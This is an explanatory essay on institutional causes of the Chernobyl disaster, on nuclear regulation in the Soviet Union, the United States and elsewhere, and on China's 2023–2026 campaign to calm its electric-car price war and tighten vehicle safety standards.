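A 1966 decree put the weapons ministry, called Medium Machine Building, in charge of reactor designs and fuel, and a separate power ministry in charge of operating the stations. Planners compared three designs for Chernobyl and found the RBMK the worst on engineering and economic grounds. In 1968 the two ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor, but the next year they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get. A private company might have made the same choice, but it would have risked a competitor waiting and building something better.

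The nuclear safety inspectors belonged to the weapons ministry until 1984. The state committee that replaced them was at most three years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. It had few staff and little money, and it still answered to the authorities in charge of building reactors and producing electricity. No law governed nuclear power, and no organisation had overall responsibility for the safety of a plant.

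The Soviet Union had demanding nuclear safety rules. Designers had to list every breach of them and get it approved. The safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed none, and the inspectors approved it in 1975. In 1991 a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg found that the design broke nine articles of the rules. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl and may have sympathized somewhat with the operators, but his commission quoted the articles and compared them with the design documents.

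### The night of the accident

The accident happened during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the cooling pumps in a blackout. The staff should have done this test before the fourth reactor opened in December 1983, but it opened without a successful one, possibly because the year's plan required it to be running by the end of the month.

On 25 April the operators cut the reactor to half power, then had to keep it there for about 11 hours because the grid needed electricity. During this time xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel. Just after midnight the power fell almost to zero. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it again, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat. They went ahead with the test even though the plan called for at least 700.

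At 1.23 a.m. the operators started the test. The pumps slowed and more of the water turned to steam. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency button, and within seconds the power surged and blew the reactor apart. Two workers died within hours, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands.

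### The 1986 and 1992 reports

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the accident on an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this explanation in the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), whose text they had agreed with the Soviet experts. The explanation also suited the Western nuclear industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International, industry spokesmen repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

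The Soviet scientists did not mention the rod fault at the Vienna meeting. Western analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the steam effect alone, so they suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987, and the advisers revised their conclusions in 1992.

| Question | Report of 1986 | Report of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rules forbid running below 700 megawatts? | Yes | No, but they should have |
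| Was it a violation to switch off the emergency cooling? | Yes | No, the chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Would the automatic shutdown that the operators blocked have saved the reactor? | Yes | Probably not, and it might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Were too few rods in the core? | Yes, in breach of the rules | Yes, and this was more dangerous than the operators had been told |
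| Did the rods add power? | Not considered | Probably, and this may have been decisive |

The IAEA's advisers still thought the operators had acted very unwisely, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. But they now put more weight on the reactor's design and on a lack of "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. They had coined that term in 1986 for the habit of putting safety first at every level, from the control room to the government.

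Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought even the second report was unfair. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected its claim that the high flow of water had made the reactor unstable. He had an obvious interest in the question, since a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison. The advisers admitted that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge but argued that it hardly mattered, because any one of several known weaknesses could have destroyed the reactor.

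### Was the command economy to blame?

Soviet planning contributed to the accident in several ways. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, planners chose the reactor design because factories could supply it, and secrecy kept operators from learning about earlier failures. Shteynberg's commission concluded that only a country with a poor safety culture could have operated such a reactor.

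But other economies have had serious nuclear accidents for partly similar reasons. In October 1957, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The British government had built it in a hurry to make plutonium, then pushed it harder to make material for a hydrogen bomb. In 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling at Fukushima, a privately owned plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

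| Accident | Owner | Who checked safety | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | British state | The organisation that ran it | Overheating during earlier maintenance |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private utilities | Separate federal commission | A similar valve failure in Ohio in 1977 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | New and weak state committee | Leningrad in 1975, rod tests in 1983 |
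| Fukushima, 2011 | Private utility | Agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | The company's own tsunami estimate in 2008 |

Someone had received a warning before each accident, regardless of who owned the reactor. State ownership does not always lead to a bad safety record. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the research funder Schmidt Sciences that China, where state companies run the reactors, has "a remarkable safety record" in nuclear power and civil aviation. The Soviet Union also built reactors cooled and moderated by pressurised water, which never had an accident like Chernobyl.

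The United States also had one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promote and license nuclear power under a 1954 law. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and promotion to another agency.

Commercial rivalry therefore seems to have affected safety less than whether anyone outside the project could discover a fault and force its owners to fix it. The Soviet system was especially weak here because it had no rival manufacturers, independent courts or free press to expose a bad design, and the ministry that might have been embarrassed controlled most of the evidence.

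### Three Mile Island and peer inspection

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody had properly warned the staff at Three Mile Island. The United States had already separated its nuclear regulator from the promoters of nuclear power, so separation alone did not ensure that warnings reached plant staff.

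The United States differed from the Soviet Union mainly in how it responded to its accident. A presidential commission published its findings within seven months and criticised the manufacturer, the utility and the NRC as well as the operators. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share reports of failures and inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but the institute has shared them among the companies' chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

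The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book of that name, because an accident at the worst plant could close all of them. They could also be open with one another, because most American utilities then had regional monopolies and a company that helped another plant did not lose customers to it. In this case, weak commercial rivalry probably did help safety, because the companies still had an outside regulator and a strong reason to watch one another.

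From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed from regulated monopolies to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that the reactors' safety records did not get worse after the change and may have improved.

Peer inspection can also fail. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the institute nor the NRC had caught the problem in time, and the NRC had let the company postpone an inspection.

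### Western help and cooperation between rivals

After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union redesigned the control rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 fast rods that could act within 2.5 seconds. It also used richer fuel and more fixed absorbers to weaken the effect of steam on reactor power. In September 1986, the IAEA's advisers had supported the aims of the first changes but said they could not fully confirm that they would work, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

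Nuclear operators from around the world extended peer inspection to Soviet plants in 1989, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. In the 1990s Western governments paid for equipment, training and safety studies at RBMK plants, but they also wanted the plants closed. Ukraine shut the last Chernobyl reactor in 2000, and Lithuania closed Ignalina in 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia kept its RBMKs running for much longer.

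Most of this help came after the Cold War. Ding's 2024 study examined when the United States succeeded and failed in helping its rivals, the Soviet Union, Russia and China, with nuclear safety and security. As Hatz describes it, he found that success depended on trust and on the complexity of the technology. A country can explain a simple safeguard in a document, but a complicated one requires engineers to work together, and they may reveal how their own weapons or plants work. Coe and Vaynman found much the same difficulty with arms inspections.

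A warning about the RBMK control rods would have been easy to share, since it needed only a page and a drawing. Secrecy within the Soviet Union was a bigger obstacle than distrust between rivals.

Experts can sometimes keep talking when governments do not. NTI (2026) reports that competition between the United States and China has derailed official work on nuclear security, but specialists from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026 at a training centre the two governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

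### The American regulator since 2025

The independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now in dispute. On 23 May 2025 Donald Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to balance safety against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC must decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within a year. It can charge less in fees if it is late, so it has a financial reason to finish quickly.

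The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) notes that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. It presents nuclear power as a way to supply industries such as AI and reduce dependence on rival countries. Faster licensing also has a reasonable safety argument, since delaying a reactor may mean more pollution from coal and gas. But for most of the period from 1954 to 1978, the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress later judged those two roles incompatible.

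In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029. A White House official assigned to the agency reportedly said that he expected it to "rubberstamp" designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC has never been fully independent of the rest of the government, and that it most needs independence from the nuclear industry. Soviet inspectors, however, had difficulty with a government that wanted more reactors, not with private industry.

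The NRC has since changed much of how it works. In February 2026 it announced that it would combine its licensing and inspection teams, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). New rules for advanced reactors omit the traditional requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", though the general radiation limits still apply, according to Campbell's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In November the agency set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. It dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

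Another rule lets companies reuse test data from reactors built for the energy and defence departments. Critics fear that some of the data will be secret and that the NRC will rely on the departments' judgement, a concern that Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft also raised. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency says it will still review every application independently. But Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs.

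The change most relevant to Chernobyl narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that has reviewed American reactors since the 1950s. The IAEA's advisers thought such an independent review would surely have found the RBMK's faults. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives serious objections.

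The committee's chairman supports the rule, and the NRC can still request a particular review. New designs should still get outside scrutiny, but older reactors may get less. The RBMK's steam effect was harmless with fresh fuel but became dangerous as the fuel aged. Engineers discovered the rod fault ten years after the first RBMK started up.

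## China's electric-car race and the state's attempt to calm it, 2023 to 2026

Chinese carmakers have dozens of commercial rivals, largely because national and local governments spent more than a decade encouraging companies to build electric cars. A price war broke out in 2023, and since 2025 the national government has tried to calm it. Officials call the problem "involution" (*neijuan*), meaning competition that exhausts all sides and leaves none better off. They are mainly concerned with "new-energy vehicles", a Chinese category that covers battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids.

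### How China got too many car factories

The national government paid subsidies for electric vehicles from 2009 to 2022, and from 2014 it exempted buyers from a 10% purchase tax. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated total support from 2009 to 2023 at about $231 billion, roughly half of it in tax exemptions.

Local governments added cheap land, loans and investment, and had a strong financial reason to. China collects much of its value-added tax where companies produce goods, and local governments keep half. If a new factory adds 10 billion yuan of value a year to cars sold in China, a 13% tax yields 1.3 billion yuan, of which local governments keep 650 million. They also gain jobs. If the factory drives down prices, factories in other provinces bear most of the lost profit.

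Local governments also set targets for growth. 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆智能网联新能源汽车零部件产业集群提升专项行动方案（2023—2027年）* (2023), a plan by the government of Chongqing, aims for 800 new car-parts companies and 700 billion yuan of revenue by 2027. Some cities rescued companies in trouble. In 2020, when the carmaker Nio was running out of money, Hefei led a 7 billion yuan investment in it and later made a profit. A carmaker that expects such a rescue has a version of the soft budget constraint that Kornai described.

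The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands selling new-energy vehicles in China in 2024 and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. Estimates of how much of its capacity the industry used that year range from about half to 72%, probably partly because they treat idle factories differently. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles.

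### The price war

Tesla cut its Chinese prices in October 2022 and again in January 2023, and other carmakers followed. In May 2025 BYD, the largest maker of new-energy vehicles, cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34%. Gasgoo's *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026) calls the price war a prisoner's dilemma, because no carmaker dares to stop discounting first.

Carmakers passed much of the pressure on to suppliers by demanding lower prices and paying late. Mizuho Bank (2025) cites reports that parts makers' net profit margin fell from 9% in 2015 to 3.8% in early 2025. Some suppliers waited nine months or more to be paid, according to *Carmakers expedite paying suppliers* (Li, 2025).

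A price war gives buyers cheaper cars. An industry with too many factories also needs its weak companies to leave, and a price war pushes them out. The case for stopping it depends on the harm to suppliers and on the risk that carmakers will cut spending on research and testing.

An agreement to stop discounting can be an illegal cartel. In July 2023, 16 carmakers signed a pledge to avoid "abnormal pricing". Two days later, the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers withdrew that wording because it conflicted with competition law.

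### What the state controls

China has a mixed economy. Several large carmakers belong to the national government or to cities, but BYD, Geely and Xiaomi are private and Tesla is American. Companies choose their own suppliers and set most of their own prices, whereas Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, would have assigned each factory its steel and its output. Carmakers can also fail. WM Motor went into bankruptcy proceedings in 2023, and the maker of Neta cars followed in 2025.

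Beijing still has far more control over carmakers than Washington does. It appoints the heads of central state companies, influences bank lending, decides which models may go on sale and licenses car exports. Under a notice from the commerce ministry's general office, 商务部办公厅 (2023), a company that gives false information can lose its right to export.

### Meetings, pledges and new rules

The industry ministry first relied on meetings and promises. In June 2025, less than three weeks after BYD's price cuts, 17 carmakers pledged to pay suppliers within 60 days, and the ministry publicly supported the pledge, according to Xinhua's *Chinese ministry backs carmakers' payment commitment to suppliers* (2025). A regulation that took effect on 1 June already required large companies to pay small and medium-sized ones within 60 days in most cases.

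A revised competition law that took effect that October bars large companies from using their stronger position to impose unreasonable payment terms on smaller ones. The government also published a draft amendment to the Price Law that defines unfair pricing more fully. In February 2026 the market regulator issued pricing guidelines for carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers. These target deceptive promotions, among other practices, according to Reuters' *China issues new auto industry guidelines to curb price wars* (2026), but ordinary discounts remain legal.

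Chinese law already banned selling below cost to drive out rivals, but cost is hard to define. Suppose a car needs 90,000 yuan of parts and labour, and the model cost 2 billion yuan to develop. If the company expects to sell 200,000 cars, development adds 10,000 yuan to each, and a price of 97,000 is below cost. If it expects to sell 400,000, development adds only 5,000, and the same price is profitable. According to Trivium China's *Beijing's Involution Toolkit*, companies also left discounts out of their revenue figures and omitted costs such as shipping and warranties. New accounting standards set a common method, which should make violations easier to prove.

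Pressure to consolidate has achieved less. The parent companies of two state-owned carmakers, Changan and Dongfeng, discussed a restructuring that many expected to lead to a merger, but the plan fell through in June 2025. The government then made Changan a separate central state company. Most of the companies that left the market did so because they ran out of money.

### Did carmakers pay faster?

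| Measure | Before or early in the campaign | End of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time carmakers' bills stay unpaid | 170 days (mid-2025) | 164 days | 187 days (mid-2026) |
| Industry profit margin | 4.3% (2024) | 4.1% (whole year) | 3.3% (January to September) |

The payment figures, from China Daily's *China sets out new financial rules for carmakers* (2026), compare what a company owes with what it spends. A carmaker that buys 1 million yuan of parts a day and owes suppliers 187 million has a figure of 187 days. Of 14 carmakers in one count, only Li Auto's figure fell between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, while Xpeng's rose by about 57 days, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国主流车企账期长至187天 官方发文要求规范账期管理* (2026).

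A carmaker could keep its promise to pay within 60 days and still make a supplier wait about 270 days for cash. For example, it could take 30 days to accept a delivery, count the 60 days from then, and on the last day pay with a bill that the supplier could not cash for another six months.

On 7 September 2026 regulators tried to close these loopholes. Carmakers must now accept ordinary parts within three working days, and parts that need testing in a vehicle within five. If they miss the three-day deadline, the parts count as accepted. Carmakers also may not force suppliers to take commercial bills instead of cash. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国规范车企账期 鼓励30天内向中小供应商付款*, a carmaker that receives frequent deliveries can still settle a month's deliveries together and count the payment period from the middle of the month, so suppliers can wait about 75 days to be paid for the earliest ones.

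Regulators said they would punish violations but gave no details, according to Reuters' *China issues stricter supplier payment rules for automakers*. The ministry has hired the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers to assess the 17 companies every year as an "independent" third party, and their first annual reports are due by 31 January 2027. Carmakers are members of the association, so it has a conflict of interest much like that of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. However, it will check a random sample of suppliers.

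The ministry says payment times have already shortened, and Yicai Global's *CAAM to Scrutinize Supplier Payment Practices at Major Chinese Carmakers* (2026) repeats the claim. A survey by the credit insurer Coface gives it some support, since only 29% of automotive suppliers reported late payments, compared with 86% of all Chinese companies surveyed. Coface partly credits the pledge, according to finews.asia's *Payment Delays Put Chinese Firms Under Pressure* (2026). But a payment is late only if it misses the agreed date, so suppliers whose contracts allow long payment periods may report few delays. The unpaid-bills figure can also rise because sales fall, since it compares older debts with current spending. The pledge may have helped some suppliers, but the carmakers' accounts do not show that the industry as a whole is paying faster.

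### Prices and profits

In January 2026 regulators summoned the carmakers and threatened severe penalties. By mid-month nearly all of the ten largest had launched new promotions, according to The Business Times' *Beijing warns carmakers as price war escalates* (2026).

Open price cuts on electric cars became less common. By June, more than 15 makers of new-energy vehicles had raised prices or tightened their offers, mainly because batteries and memory chips had become more expensive. Most cuts were on petrol cars, according to City News Service's *China Car Market Shifts from Price Wars to Rivalry in New Models* (2026). In *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, Shu (2026) also sees a cooling price war and less pressure on suppliers' margins.

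Carmakers' profits have not recovered. According to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026), the industry's margin in September 2026 was 1.4%, the lowest monthly figure on record. Over the first nine months, the industry earned a profit of about 11,000 yuan per vehicle, on revenue per vehicle of 344,000 yuan across the whole supply chain. A further price cut of 1%, with no change in costs, would remove nearly a third of that profit.

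The price war only partly explains the fall in profits. Metals and semiconductors cost more, the government halved the purchase-tax break for new-energy vehicles in 2026, and car sales to Chinese buyers were down 22% for the year by mid-October. Profits might have fallen further without the campaign, so the figures don't prove that it had no effect. In February, an analyst at the dealers' association said that the "price war" had become a "value war" and that losses had fallen sharply in late 2025, but the improvement did not last. Trivium China concluded that the campaign "hasn't worked" in its first year.

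### Cheap loans, extra features and exports

Carmakers found ways to compete without cutting list prices. Tesla extended its interest-free loans to five years. For a buyer who would otherwise pay 4% interest, a five-year interest-free loan of 100,000 yuan is worth about 9,500 yuan off the price. In November 2026 many brands cut the deposit on such loans from 70,000 or 80,000 yuan to 30,000 or 40,000, according to a column on Sina Finance (2026).

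Others added equipment. The Leapmotor A10 went on sale in March 2026 at 65,800 to 86,800 yuan. It is available with lidar, a laser sensor that carmakers usually put in cars costing 200,000 yuan or more. Leapmotor sold over 110,000 cars in the first quarter but lost 390 million yuan, and its gross margin fell from 15% to 9.4%.

Companies also compete by bringing out new models quickly. Chinese carmakers now develop a car in 18 to 24 months, compared with three to five years for a petrol car. In the first five months of 2026 they released more than 500 new or modified models. A campaign against discounts may increase the pressure to rush out driving software and new hardware, which can be more dangerous than cutting prices.

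The largest shift has been into exports. According to Interfax (2026), sales of passenger cars in China fell by 28.1% in September 2026 from a year earlier, while vehicle exports rose by 61.4% to 1.05 million. The rise in exports offset roughly 60% of the fall at home in vehicle numbers, although the export figure also includes trucks and buses. The campaign did not cause all of this shift, because exports were growing well before it began and weak demand at home gave companies another reason to sell abroad.

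The government has also begun to respond to price competition abroad. In September three regulators told carmakers to avoid sharp price swings in foreign markets (Yu, *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance*, 2026). From 1 April 2027 the government will cut the value-added tax refund on exported new-energy vehicles from 13% to 9%. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association told Global Times that the cut is partly meant to curb low-price competition abroad (*China to lower NEV export tax rebates from 13% to 9%*, 2026). On a car exported at a pre-tax price of 100,000 yuan, the exporter will lose 4,000 yuan, or 4% of the price, which is more than the industry's average profit margin in 2026. Carmakers that rely on the refund will have to charge more, cut costs or build cars abroad.

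### Safety rules after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance approached roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province at 116 kilometres an hour. The car warned of an obstacle and the driver took over, but within about four seconds of the warning it hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, killing three students.

Driver assistance can steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. On 16 April the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, to stop testing unproven software on customers, and to get approval before sending out important updates. The ministry followed this quick response with binding standards. Regulators had approved a stricter battery standard the day before the crash.

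| Rule | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | No fire or explosion after one cell overheats | New models from July 2026, existing ones from July 2027 |
| Door handles | Mechanical release inside and outside each side door | New models from January 2027, existing ones from January 2029 |
| Driver assistance | Monitoring of the driver, data recording, and track and road tests | Takes effect January 2027 |
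| Automated driving | At least as safe as a competent, attentive driver | Takes effect July 2027 |
| Automatic emergency braking | Compulsory performance requirements and tests for light vehicles | Takes effect January 2028 |

The previous battery standard required only a warning five minutes before a fire or explosion, to let passengers get out. The new one adds tests for impacts from below and for safety after repeated fast charging.

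The door rule addresses electric handles that can fail when a crash cuts the power. China was the first country to require mechanical releases that work from inside and outside the car, according to Michigan Public (2026). An outside handle must withstand a pull of 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person. New models have until January 2028 to meet the requirement to leave room for a hand, as Monika (2026) explains in *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles*.

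The driver-assistance standard has more detailed rules for how a car monitors its driver than the equivalent United Nations regulation does, according to The Beijing News (2026). Some older systems only sensed small pulls on the steering wheel, so drivers hung weights on it to imitate a hand. Cars will now need wheels that detect skin and sensors that watch the driver, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. Cui says carmakers will also have to validate any update that affects automated driving before they release it, including with road tests. About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China have driver assistance, so the standard will affect most of the market.

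The standard may take years to have its full effect. An April 2026 draft, described in Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, gave new models 13 months and existing models 25 months to comply after the standard took effect. If the final version kept those periods, some existing models could remain below the standard until February 2029.

The enforcement record is therefore short, since only the 2025 restrictions and the battery rule for new models were in force by late 2026, and the battery rule was less than six months old. The restrictions on advertising did not stop drivers from trusting the systems too much. In October 2025 a Changan car using driver assistance hit a broken-down lorry in Jiangxi province and killed a family of three. The driver had taken his hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds, long enough to travel roughly 400 metres at 110 kilometres an hour.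 Investigators mainly blamed distraction and over-reliance on the system. Detecting inattentive drivers should prevent more such crashes than restricting advertising.

### How much can Beijing control?

China has sometimes restrained an industry quickly. In 2016 it planned to close at least 100 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity within five years, and it said it had closed 150 million by 2018. State companies owned much of that capacity, and Beijing gave each province a closure target that inspectors could check. In the car campaign, the government has asked companies to behave differently but has not decided which factories should close.

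Local governments have reasons to resist closures, and some have helped carmakers avoid the effects of weak demand. In 2025 Reuters found that at least 20 local governments had supported exports of "zero-mileage used cars", which are new cars that traders register and then sell abroad as second-hand. The practice let companies report a sale in China even though no driver there had bought the car. From January 2026 the national government made it harder to export cars within 180 days of registration.

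Like local governments, the central government wants growth, which also makes the race harder to calm. In September 2025, three months after the payment pledge, national ministries set a target of about 15.5 million new-energy vehicle sales for the year, 20% more than in 2024. A manager who heard both messages could reasonably conclude that losing market share was riskier than offering another discount.

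The safety standards have a better chance of working because they apply to every company that wants to sell a model in China, and a requirement such as mechanical door handles does not force a city to close its factory. The government could also restrict output directly, as the FAA did with Boeing, but it would then have to decide which provinces lose production.
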